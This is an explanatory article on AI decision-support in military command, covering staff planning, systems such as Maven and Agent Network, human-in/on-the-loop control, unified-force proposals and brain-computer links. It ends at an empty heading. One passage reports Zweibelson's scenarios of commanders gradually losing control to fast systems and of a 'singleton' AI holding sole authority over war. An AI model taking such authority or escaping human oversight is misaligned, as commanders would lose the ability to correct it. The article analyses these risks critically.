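# Military units that anticipate and act as one with AI: over-reliance, groupthink and human oversight

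## How a military unit decides, and where AI prediction enters

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming reports, forecast what an opponent will do next and suggest a response. Some military writers propose going much further, linking people and machines so closely that a whole force would sense, predict and act together. They compare such a force to a single organism, though this is not an established military concept. Critics worry about what the force would do if its forecast were wrong and everyone in it believed the forecast. Judging either side requires knowing how a headquarters decides without AI, because the software takes over parts of a process that armies have developed over two centuries.

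### One decision, from first report to order

In an invented example, a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers holds one bank of a river, with a battalion in reserve behind it. At two in the morning, a drone films trucks gathering in a wood opposite the northern crossing. A patrol hears engines. Radio operators have picked up a burst of signals from the same area, and the supply officer reports that the reserve battalion has enough fuel for one long move.

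Nobody keeps track of all this at once, least of all the colonel in command. According to an article on headquarters staffing in the defence journal War on the Rocks, staffs exist because no commander can absorb everything a decision depends on while further decisions keep arriving. Armies therefore divide the work among sections. An intelligence section follows the enemy, an operations section follows the brigade's own troops, and others follow supplies, artillery and communications. Each section keeps a *running estimate*, an assessment of its own area that it updates as reports come in. The estimate should give the commander something she can use, so that night the intelligence officer interprets the engine noises for her. He tells her that they are probably bridging trucks and that the enemy will probably try to cross in the north before dawn.

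Dividing the work causes problems. According to the same article, Army commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs show them raw data instead of a usable conclusion. Each new specialty in a headquarters, such as cyber or space, also adds an estimate that somebody has to reconcile with all the others.

The staff then drafts *courses of action*, the candidate plans to put before the commander. The US Army's formal method for this is the military decision-making process, which *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes as seven steps from receiving the mission to issuing the order. In between, the staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests each one against likely enemy reactions, compares them and asks the commander to approve one. With dawn three hours away, the brigade's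 officers run a shortened version. They bring the colonel three options: move the reserve north now, shell the wood, or keep the reserve where it is and send a second drone to look. A thorough plan would also include *branches*, which are changes to the plan prepared in case events unfold differently, and *sequels*, which are the operations that would follow each possible outcome.

The colonel decides to move the reserve. This is the *command* part of "command and control", because she has the authority to decide and is responsible for what follows. *Control* is the monitoring and steering that comes afterwards.

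Her order is to have no enemy foothold on the near bank by noon, and it leaves the route and positions to the battalion. This practice, in which the commander states the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it, is called *mission command*. On the way north, the battalion's commander learns that boats are landing two kilometres south of where the staff expected them. He turns toward the boats without asking, because the aim was not to hold one particular stretch of bank. McDowell and colleagues trace mission command to Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal, whose armies had outgrown their communications. He trained officers so uniformly that they could predict one another's actions without exchanging messages. McDowell and colleagues hope that AI systems will let leaders at different levels do the same when the enemy jams their radios.

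John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, reduced the sequence to four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. In his *OODA loop*, the drone film and the patrol's report belong to observing, the intelligence estimate to orienting, the colonel's choice to deciding and the battalion's march to acting. New reports then start the cycle again. The usual lesson, as Delaporte (2026) puts it in *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*, is that whoever completes the cycle faster than the opponent has the advantage. Much of the case for AI in headquarters rests on that lesson, but it holds only if the orientation is sound, because a brigade that misreads the trucks and moves in five minutes gets to the wrong place sooner.

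In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) complain that US military planning has not changed fundamentally since Napoleon codified the general staff in 1803, and that it produces binders which take two years to write. Their criticism is to be expected, since they were writing for Scale AI, a company that develops planning software for the Pentagon. But McDowell and colleagues, most of whom work for the Army's own research laboratory, also call the current process linear and time-consuming. They warn, however, that attempts to bring in new technology often replace the repetition, the briefings in several forms and the restating of plans in new words that give commanders and staffs enough common understanding and trust to work together. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of how the Army might pair soldiers with AI, makes a related observation that the best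 staffs absorb their commander's style and needs over time. A tool that speeds up planning may therefore also remove some of the work through which officers come to understand the plan.

### The same night with software

In the same case with AI in the headquarters, software places the drone film, the patrol's report and the radio burst on one map, matched by time and place, a process called *data fusion*. A model trained on past traffic marks the wood as an anomaly because no vehicles had stopped there for a month. Another model forecasts a 60 percent chance of a crossing in the north before dawn. A text-generating system drafts the courses of action, and another program ranks the trucks, a radar and a command post as targets and matches each to a weapon. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, covers data fusion, anomaly detection,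 target ranking and weapon recommendation.

Forecasts also have a place in routine work such as supply. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and moves supplies for the US forces, wants to use predictive analytics to spot needs before shortages become urgent. Some weapon parts take two to five years to procure, so a forecast can be more useful than a fast reaction.

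A demonstration by the software company Palantir, described by Delaporte, follows Boyd's loop almost exactly. An algorithm detects unusual activity, and a chat assistant helps the analyst work out which enemy unit it might be. The analyst asks for options, and the system offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team, then proposes approach routes and jamming equipment for the chosen option. A person makes the final decision. McDowell and colleagues imagined a more ambitious suite that would develop and analyse plans simultaneously, give each a probability of success and an estimate of uncertainty, and accept corrections in plain language, such as being told to approach from the other side. This was a research vision in 2024, but in a later trial at Nellis Air Force Base, software drafted courses of action in under a minute from data that people had prepared.

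All these programs are *decision-support systems*, which analyse data and offer assessments, forecasts or recommendations while a person formally decides. Staff and software may also form a *human-machine team*, in which people and AI systems depend on each other to carry out one task. The Atlantic Council wants that term to cover software without a body as well as drones that fly beside a piloted aircraft, because most of the interaction is already with algorithms. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* sets a stricter test, which requires team members to depend on one another. An infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are not teammates, and several people who each report separately to the same superior are not a team.

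By that test, the brigade's map display is a tool. If the intelligence section stops keeping its own estimate and instead feeds and corrects the software's, the section and the software have become a team, for better or worse. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist whom the committee cites, would avoid the word "team". He fears that it misleads users about what the machine can do, and he prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave the person in charge. The committee grants that his arguments have merit and that current systems fall well short of a good teammate. It keeps the word because it wants designers to aim at coordination and mutual support, and it says that calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal authority.

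### Prediction and judgment

A prediction states what is likely. A judgment settles what to do about it, and the same prediction can support opposite judgments.

Suppose that the colonel accepts the 60 percent forecast. Let *L* be the loss if the enemy crosses and the reserve is not there, and *C* the loss from moving the reserve, whether or not the enemy comes. If moving the reserve would stop a crossing, the simplest rule is to move it when the probability of a crossing times *L* exceeds *C*, which makes the threshold probability *C*/*L*. With *L* at 10 and *C* at 2, the threshold is 20 percent and she moves the reserve. If the reserve also guards the road by which civilians are leaving a town, she might put *C* at 8. The threshold then rises to 80 percent, and on the same forecast she leaves the reserve where it is. No sensor measures *C* or *L*, which express how much risk she will accept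 and for whose sake. The War on the Rocks article reserves decisions of that kind for the commander, even in a headquarters where machines do most of the analysis.

The distinction is harder to maintain in software than on paper. A ranked list of courses of action reflects a judgment about what matters, because somebody chose how heavily to weigh speed, the unit's own casualties and harm to civilians. McDowell and colleagues would let the staff change these weights during planning, for example to penalise options that put soldiers in more danger. If nobody changes them, a commander who takes the top option also accepts someone else's judgment, perhaps made months earlier and without this operation in mind.

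### In, on and out of the loop

People who discuss military AI usually describe human control with three labels. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, it acts and nobody can intervene. The loop here is the machine's cycle of sensing and acting, which is narrower than Boyd's. Having a human on the loop is close to what engineers call supervisory control. The National Academies explain that in supervisory control a person sets the goals, monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong.

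The labels suit a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because there is one act, firing, and one operator, who either must press a button to allow it or can press one to stop it. Even for weapons, official US policy has been looser than the labels suggest. The 2012 directive that the National Academies quote calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and doesn't require real-time control.

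A staff process has no single moment equivalent to firing a weapon. By the time the colonel approves a plan, software has set aside most of the night's reports, flagged one wood and passed over another, estimated a probability and ranked one option first. The headquarters as a whole is neither "in the loop" nor "out of the loop", because the colonel approves the order but no human was in the loop for the reports that the software set aside and no officer opened.

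Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, deals with this by sorting tasks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that his headquarters decides which tasks its AI agents may do alone and which a human should check, and that for now a human is in the loop for all of them (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). That works where tasks can be clearly separated. Tadross and Jonker apply the labels to planning, and expect the commander to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In planning, it is much less clear whether she would be watching thousands of simulations, the options they produce, or the final orders.

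### What is in use in late 2026

The Maven Smart System is the nearest real counterpart to the software in the river example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because drones and satellites were collecting more images than analysts could look at. Palantir now develops the government-owned platform, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Users see the result on a digital map, and every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters for a region or function) has the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the military can now identify a target, develop a course of action and act on it "all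 from one system".

Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that a senior official linked the rise to the war with Iran, where US forces used Maven for targeting. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, by Stanley's count in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In September 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) promised the platform to all Marines. By Terrill's account, however, only specific commands could use it, and only over a secret network, until a new licence took effect on 1 October 2026. The Marines have meanwhile replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, so the same software now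 carries reports from subordinate units and shows commanders the overall picture.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, applies AI to a later step in the staff process. Defense One (2026) defines an *agent* as software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a scheduled search. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Agent Network builds on the Palantir technology that underlies Maven. Officials said the first uses would include military decision-making and "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

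The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, says it covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Both descriptions can be true if a person approves each strike, but software could still have a large role in everything before that approval. The launch announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing and operational evaluation, but no results from either.

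GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a website where department staff can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and has since added versions of Grok and ChatGPT. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that the ChatGPT version supports "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning and logistics, and quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth telling the workforce that AI "should be your teammate". When Grok was added, the Department of War counted 1.7 million unique users among more than three million personnel. By late September, a top official cited more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Few of these users are choosing targets, but many may be drafting the documents that a headquarters uses to plan.

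The Army is building a newer system called Next Generation Command and Control, for which the defence company Anduril announced an award of up to $1.8 billion on 5 October 2026. Its data layer also includes Palantir software, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. Units have also begun to build their own agents on top of Maven and GenAI.mil. In November Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force that helps them do this, said that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and that another had cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures, which come from MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, measure time saved and don't show whether the agents' work was accurate.

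## The idea of a force that thinks and acts as one

Maven and Agent Network speed up the work of a headquarters. Some military writers want to extend the same connections to the whole force, down to each soldier and drone. This *unified force* is meant to sense, predict and act as one through shared data and AI. Its parts could share any of four things, and proposals that sound alike often differ over which of the four they mean.

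In the brigade on the river, each additional kind of sharing gives soldiers more information and leaves them less of the interpreting to do. If the units share data, the reserve battalion can open the drone film itself instead of waiting for a summary. If they share a common picture, the colonel and a platoon leader see the same map, on which a person or a program has already labelled the trucks as bridging trucks. If they share a forecast, the 60 percent chance of a crossing appears on every screen at once. The most ambitious proposals add signals from the brain, so that software would register a sentry's alarm at an engine noise before he reached for his radio.

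### Connecting everything

In September 2017, the journalist Patrick Tucker wrote in Defense One's *The Future the US Military is Constructing* that the heads of the US armed services were all moving towards what he called a "giant, armed nervous system". Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, told him, "I want to network everything to everything." General David Goldfein of the Air Force compared his plans to the way Tesla's self-driving cars avoid a pothole after a car ahead has hit it. He wanted aircraft to share information about enemy jamming in the same way, so that others would automatically steer clear of it. *Future Peace*, a later book on technology and war, uses Tucker's phrase as a chapter title.

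The officers mostly proposed sharing data. The Navy had already tried a small version, in which the pilot of a Marine F-35B sent targeting data to a destroyer, which shot down a target drone. Richardson wanted to go further because he thought rivals could now observe almost as well as the United States, so the advantage would go to whoever made better use of what they saw. He added that once platforms are linked, progress is "factorial", but the number of links grows more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of units linked. A group of *n* soldiers contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which makes 36 for a squad of nine and almost eight million for a brigade of 4,000. Each soldier's attention stays the same as the links multiply, so a network that connects everyone still needs a way to decide who should receive what.

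In *Swarming and the future of conflict*, written for RAND in 2000, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt proposed breaking a military force into platoon-sized "pods", grouped in company-sized "clusters" and scattered across the battlefield. The pods would converge on an enemy from all directions, strike, disperse and repeat the attack as needed. Each pod would also report what it saw, making the force a "sensory organization". A small command element would keep *topsight*, a view of the whole, and intervene sparingly. Their rule was central strategy with decentralised tactics. They thought that, under the best conditions, such a force might need only a tenth of the usual ground troops.

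The historical evidence for their proposal is limited. They count the Mongols, whose "Arrow Riders" carried news to the overall commander, and the British fighter pilots of 1940 among the successes, but admit that they had to search widely for cases from before the twentieth century. They also describe a failure, the US Army's Force XXI programme, which networked a whole force without reorganising it. In experiments, the resulting flood of information at times badly weakened command.

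General Stanley McChrystal built a common picture of events with much simpler equipment. In *Team of Teams* (2015), he describes the "shared consciousness" he tried to create while commanding a special operations task force in Iraq. He opened its operations and intelligence briefing, held almost every day by video link, to thousands of people, including staff of other agencies, and gave junior leaders more authority to act on what they heard. By his account, raids rose from 18 a month in August 2004 to about 300 a month two years later. The number of raids is weak evidence of what they achieved, and the briefing does not explain the whole increase, because the task force also gained drones and intelligence analysts over the same period. The shared consciousness he describes came from people talking and listening to one another for up to two hours, and did not depend on machine forecasts.

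US Special Operations Command later focused on the individual soldier. After giving up on an armoured "Iron Man" suit in 2019, it turned to the *hyper-enabled operator*, a soldier whose sensors, radio links and software would give him the information he needed when he needed it. This would improve his own decisions, but it would connect him more to data than to what his comrades were thinking.

By late 2026 the Army had some of the shared data that Richardson and Goldfein wanted. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division says in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) that Next Generation Command and Control puts information from many sources into one data layer that every level of the division can open. It is hard to establish how much faster this makes the division, because Osborn writes in one sentence that the Army now goes from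 identifying a target to attacking it in milliseconds, and in the next paragraph that the time has fallen from minutes to seconds.

### Sharing a forecast

Soldiers have relied on machines for prediction since the Second World War, when German bombers flew too fast for gunners using range tables and hand calculation. According to Defense One's *The Army Wants AI to Read Soldiers' Minds*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that gun and gunner had to merge through instruments, so that the shell would arrive where the aircraft was going to be. Air defence remains the easiest setting for machine prediction, because physics limits where a missile can go, while an enemy commander can change his mind. The Russian magazine Эксперт, in *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны* ("How artificial intelligence is changing the rules of war"), rates current AI above both people and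 older automatic systems at predicting the paths of airborne targets and choosing weapons to stop them.

Proposals for a shared forecast on land therefore have to cover intentions as well as trajectories. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described "human-machine collaborative battle networks" that would fight an opposing network at high speed (CNAS, 2020). The first step in its plan was to train US forces to "trust and exploit" what AI could do. This takes for granted that AI can be trusted, a question the Army was still trying to settle six years later. According to the foreword to *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph on AI in military command, the central challenge is to determine when commanders should trust conclusions that machines have helped to produce.

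The most recent detailed proposal is *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026), by three researchers at the US National Defense University who state that the views are their own. They write about *cognitive warfare*, the contest over what populations and leaders believe and how they decide. They object that machines now help with observing at the start of the decision cycle and with carrying out orders at the end, while people do the slow work in between. The staff samples public opinion a few times early on, and opinion may have changed by the time the order goes out.

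The three writers would rearrange Boyd's loop. Machines would observe, orient and act at their own speed, sampling the environment throughout. A person would supervise the cycle from outside, setting the aim, the limits and the criteria for engaging a target. Humans would take back direct control at the moment of decision, because the writers regard leaving that decision to a machine as an "unacceptable exchange" of accountability for speed. They want to synchronise the commander's understanding with a changing environment, a narrower aim than connecting every soldier to every other.

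The scheme is weakest between orienting and deciding, because the machine supplies most of the orientation. The person who returns to make the decision must either accept the machine's account of the situation or spend time building a different one, which loses some of the speed the scheme was meant to gain. Murray and his colleagues illustrate the two cycles with a diagram but report no trial showing which choice commanders make.

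In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson expects such supervisors to lose control gradually. He adds two positions to the usual ones in, on and out of the loop. A person *behind the loop* trails a system that is too fast to follow, and a person *under the loop* lives with decisions that a superior intelligence makes for everyone. He suggests that during this shift people may become "willing" but "unwitting" participants, who like the results but no longer understand how the machine reaches them.

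Zweibelson also describes the closest thing in this literature to a literal hive mind. People networked through AI, he writes, could work collectively like the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who share one mind. The links would cut bureaucratic delay and speed up the slowest members until the group outperformed any unassisted opponent. A companion essay, *The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023), considers a force with only one mind. He takes the term *singleton* from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a single authority that can solve every major coordination problem, and asks what war would become if an AI held that position. Zweibelson calls the enhanced humans and the singleton hypothetical, probably decades away and perhaps impossible, but he objects that armed forces are buying the early versions without discussing where they lead.

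### How a group can think without sharing a mind

Groups already think together in a more modest sense, without implants or AI. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied this on the bridge of a US Navy helicopter carrier and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). When near land, the navigation team had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sighted landmarks through a telescopic instrument and read their compass bearings. They reported the bearings by telephone to a third sailor, who wrote them in a log. A fourth, the plotter, drew each bearing as a line on the chart. Three lines should meet at a point, but in practice they formed a small triangle that contained the ship. A large triangle was a sign that somebody had made a mistake.

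No one on the team did the whole calculation. The sailors outside didn't need to know where the ship was, and the plotter never looked at the landmarks. The telescopes, the log and the printed chart also did part of the work. Hutchins called this *distributed cognition*, meaning thinking done by a group and its tools together rather than in any one person's head. Once, the ship lost power on its way into harbour and the main compass failed. The team had to add up several corrections by hand for each bearing, and it struggled through dozens of bearings before settling into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic that nobody had designed.

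The bridge team also made forecasts. The plotter marked where the ship should be at the next fix, and within minutes the new lines of position showed whether he was right. This fast, independent check is a large part of why the team could be trusted. By contrast, a forecast that an enemy will attack before dawn cannot be checked until dawn, after the reserve has moved.

Peter Layton applies the same idea to military AI in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), an essay published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. He describes human-machine teaming as shared cognition, or at least "distributed, collective thinking", between two partners who think differently. He thinks how designers weight the person and the machine matters more than the usual question of which is in charge, because the weighting will influence what kind of war the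 team fights.

Layton expects a team that relies heavily on AI software to favour attrition. Manoeuvre warfare tries to paralyse the enemy's commanders through surprise, which depends on psychology, and he thinks AI can neither understand nor quantify psychology. Positional warfare tries to destroy soldiers and equipment faster than the enemy can replace them, which software can model because soldiers and equipment can be counted. If both sides rely on such software, the front may stagnate. He suggests that this partly explains the turn to positional fighting in Ukraine in 2023, though he calls the idea "conceivable, but unprovable". Ukrainian forces were then making wider use of Delta, a system that combines battlefield information from many sources.

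It would be hard to prove because minefields, prepared defences and drones that spot any gathering of vehicles would also have slowed the front. Layton's other case, Israel's use of the Lavender targeting system in Gaza, fits his mechanism better. Ordinary fighters were easier to find than senior commanders, so they came to dominate the lists of targets. However, even without AI, armies have drifted towards what they can count. American headquarters in Vietnam reported progress by counting enemy dead. Software may strengthen that habit, but showing by how much would require a war game played with and without it.

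### Signals from the brain

Jean Vettel, a neuroscientist at the Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues studied how regions of the brain synchronize during one task and then regroup for the next. Defense One reports that they hoped to use these patterns to infer what a person intends to do, seconds to minutes before the person does it. A targeting aid in a tank could then adjust to its own gunner, since these shifts differ from person to person. But the data came from MRI scanners, which soldiers can't wear on patrol, and Vettel's account of the military use assumed that someone would invent much better sensors.

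Most of this literature envisions more than the existing equipment can do. DSIAC's *Pervasive Computing Environment and Thought Sensors May Improve Soldier-Soldier and Soldier-Machine Communication* (2016) opens with helmets whose thought sensors let soldiers communicate with one another and with robots, but the Army's scientists had built a prototype that transmitted hand gestures. The National Interest's *How the U.S. Army Wants to Use Electrical Signals from the Human Brain* (2020) describes a computer that would use soldiers' brains as sensors and combine a squad's several viewpoints to find hidden vehicles. Business Insider's *The US military is talking about tinkering with soldiers' brains* (2019) covers a Defense Department study that expected "cyborg soldiers" to be possible by 2050, with neural implants that might let one soldier control several drones. The U.S. Naval Institute's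 *Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Game Changers* describes a pilot who sees through a sensor on the aircraft as if through a third eye, and makes the boldest claim about speed, that the interface will "press fast forward on the OODA loop".

Some of the experiments worked. RAND notes in its assessment of brain-computer interfaces that quadriplegic patients had carried out basic operations in an F-35 simulator by thought. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of one paralysed woman at 62 words a minute, with roughly one word in four wrong. In 2024 a team in California reached about 97 percent accuracy with one man, at about 32 words a minute. Both patients had electrodes implanted in the brain, which is a lot to ask of a healthy soldier who can talk, and it is also unclear whether he could freely consent.

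DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a wearable system for lookouts called the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System. It used a lookout's brain response to pick out possible threats in surveillance images, including some that the lookout had not consciously noticed. It detected 91 percent of threats, against 53 percent for a commercial surveillance system that the Army and Marines used, and it raised five false alarms an hour among more than 2,300 events. Of the results here, this comes closest to using a soldier's brain as a military sensor. The system sends one kind of signal in one direction, from a person watching a screen to a computer.

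Direct links between human brains have so far carried little information. At the University of Washington, Rajesh Rao and colleagues (2014) had three pairs of people play a video game. The sender imagined moving a hand to fire a cannon, electrodes on the scalp picked up the signal, and a magnetic pulse to the receiver's brain made the receiver's hand jerk onto a touchpad. The pairs' success rates ranged from 25 to 83 percent. In the same year, Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from one person in India to three in France at about two bits a minute. The receivers perceived each binary digit as a flash of light or no flash. In the BrainNet experiment (2019), five groups of three people played a game like Tetris, in which two senders each gave a receiver a single yes or no on whether to rotate a block. The groups averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 50 percent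 expected by chance.

At two bits a minute and five bits a letter, sending a four-letter word takes ten minutes. Ordinary speech carries about 39 bits a second across a range of languages, according to a 2019 study by Christophe Coupé and colleagues, so a soldier speaking over a radio communicates more than a thousand times as fast as the sender in Grau's experiment. A linked squad would need nine people to send and receive while moving, frightened and under fire, and no published experiment has come close to that. The best small units already have some of the closeness that the technology is supposed to provide. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* describes soldiers who recognise a comrade in the dark by silhouette and gait, a skill that comes from long familiarity.

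### The case for a unified force

Together, the proposals rest on four premises: the side that acts faster wins; modern weapons force units to disperse, and dispersed units need coordination; a shared forecast can provide that coordination; and the benefit of acting together outweighs the risk that all the units make the same mistake.

The evidence that AI speeds up military action is strongest where the action itself is fast. Atlantic Council's *Fighting a land war in the digital age* gives the example of GIS ARTA, Ukraine's artillery software, which takes a drone's image of a Russian gun, compares it with other intelligence and produces a firing solution within minutes. The gun crew may not know a drone has found them until the first shell lands. At the African Lion exercise in Morocco, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that his team had made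 a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. This is one officer's estimate from one drill, in which a person still approved the target, but it is believable that such decisions have become faster.

Faster decisions help less when the unit then has to move. If a colonel's staff needs two hours to decide and the reserve needs three to march, cutting the decision to three minutes shortens the response from five hours to just over three. The enemy can also use the same software, in which case both sides may decide faster without either gaining an advantage. Murray and colleagues want fast machines, but they expect command advantage to depend less on speeding up individual decision cycles than on keeping the commander's understanding in line with events.

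Forces also need to disperse. Large headquarters have become targets, and the Atlantic Council recommends spreading the senior ones over concealed locations and keeping the tactical ones small and mobile. Arquilla and Ronfeldt went further and argued that swarming depends entirely on rapid communication. But coordination doesn't have to pass through a live network. Moltke's officers got it from common training, and the battalion that turned towards the boats got it from a clear order. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing Special Operations Forces (SOF) 2040 (Part 3)* predicts that special operations troops will face communications blackouts in which they can rely only on the commander's intent. It also warns that automation can increase operators' mental load, because they have to filter what the machines produce. A force could reasonably buy the network and still train to operate without it.

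Unlike a shared order, a shared forecast can let two companies begin moving towards the same place before anyone tells them to, which saves a round of messages. For this to work, each company has to know that its neighbour has the same forecast, that the neighbour's version is equally recent, and that the neighbour's commander will draw the same conclusion. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because commanders weigh losses differently. If the forecast gives an event a 60 percent chance, one may move and another may wait. To prevent this, proponents could have the software recommend a response along with the forecast, but it would then be making judgments for the whole force, which goes beyond the purpose of a shared forecast.

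Acting as one is worth the risk only if the forecast is right often enough. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *G* what the force gains by acting together on a correct forecast, and *H* what it loses by acting together on a wrong one, both compared with letting units act separately. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, if *p* exceeds *H*/(*G* + *H*). If *H* is three times *G*, the forecast has to be right more than 75 percent of the time, so the 60 percent forecast at the river would not justify committing the whole brigade.

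Connecting units more closely raises *G*, because more of them arrive at the right place together, but it also raises *H*, because fewer are elsewhere when the forecast is wrong. A better network therefore doesn't necessarily lower the accuracy the forecast needs, and may raise it. Proponents have measured minutes saved, which are relevant to *G*. Estimates of *H* are much harder to find, partly because exercises seldom let a force act together on a forecast that is badly wrong.

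### Ants, cells and soldiers

Comparing an army to an organism leaves unclear who should command it. In a nervous system, the brain receives signals from the limbs and tells them what to do. Zweibelson, in *Let Me Tell You About The Birds And The Bees*, points out that a queen bee issues no orders and doesn't know what the rest of the colony is doing. Workers respond to local conditions and to their neighbours, and the colony's clever behaviour emerges from those responses. Someone who wants a force to act "as one" could mean either arrangement, and the two need very different networks.

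Arquilla and Ronfeldt drew lessons from ants, bees and wolf packs, but wrote that military swarming cannot be modelled closely on animal swarming. The computer models of swarms they reviewed had no central control. They doubted that a real force could do without it, because someone has to keep the units from all converging on the same target. They wanted a human commander, a role with no equivalent in an ant colony, who has "topsight", or a view of the whole operation, and resists the temptation to interfere.

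In 2012, as a lead planner for NATO, Zweibelson borrowed a method from bees to work out how far to shrink the Afghan security forces, then 352,000 strong. Scout bees each inspect one possible site for a new colony and then try to win over the others. Zweibelson split his planners into five small teams, each of which war-gamed one option without examining the other four. The teams then presented their findings, and the group gradually settled on one option. He did not tell them they were imitating bees, partly because he expected military planners to reject the idea. By his account, NATO's members accepted the result. No second group tackled the same problem in the ordinary way, so the case cannot show that the method led to a better choice.

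The comparison with bees can also support a conclusion its users rarely draw, that people should form their own views before they confer. The bee method began by keeping five teams apart, so that each formed its own view before anyone tried to persuade anyone else. A force whose screens all show the same forecast from the start would skip that stage.

The comparison is weakest on why the parts cooperate. The cells of a body carry the same genes and die when the body dies. Most worker ants leave no offspring, so their genes survive only if the colony does. They would gain little by holding back and cannot decide to. A soldier at the northern crossing can die there while the headquarters that sent her survives, and she can foresee this. She can also doubt the forecast, ask for the reasons behind it, delay, or refuse. Zweibelson similarly argues that ants can only organise as a swarm, whereas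 people can choose how they make decisions and later change their minds.

Proponents could point out that armies have always used drill to train soldiers to act together despite fear and private doubts, and a unit whose members all hesitated would be useless. But the same armies also train junior leaders to depart from the plan when it no longer fits. Acting on its own judgment would be a symptom of disease in an animal's limb, but it was part of the job for the battalion commander who turned south towards the boats.

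## Acting on a forecast

When the battalion commander turned towards the boats, he was reacting to something already happening. The colonel had sent him north because of a forecast, committing her reserve to meet a crossing that might never have come. *Anticipatory action* means acting on a forecast before the event happens. It gains time, which is valuable when the reserve needs three hours to march, but it also uses fuel and tires soldiers for events that may not occur.

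### Teammates, supplies and the enemy

A unit can anticipate what its own members will do, what supplies and repairs it will need, or what the enemy will do. Software that is good at one of these may be poor at the others.

Teammates are the easiest to anticipate because they want to be predictable. A gunner who has trained with a platoon for a year knows roughly where it will go when it comes under fire. He can ask if he is unsure, and somebody usually corrects him within minutes if he guesses wrong.

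Fuel use and repairs are somewhat harder to forecast, but deception isn't a problem with an army's own trucks. Armies have records from thousands of engines, and a mechanic who opens a gearbox can see whether it was about to fail. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts that testing and past performance can justify trust in software that describes the current state of maintenance or supplies. Forecasting next week's fuel use requires more than describing the current state, because consumption depends on how much fighting there is, which is partly up to the enemy.

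An enemy commander, by contrast, wants to be unpredictable. If he learns that drones are looking for trucks in woods, he can hide his trucks in barns and leave a few in a wood as bait. A pattern in his past behaviour becomes less useful once he knows somebody is using it against him. Data on him is also scarce. The brigade's vehicles can supply thousands of fuel readings in a day, while he may try to cross this river only once in the war.

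Acting on the forecast can also remove the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose the reserve moves north, enemy scouts see it arrive, and the enemy commander calls off the crossing. The brigade's log will show a forecast attack that never happened, just as it would if he had never meant to cross. The colonel may learn the truth later from a prisoner or a captured order, but for many forecasts no such evidence will emerge.

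### How often an alarm is right

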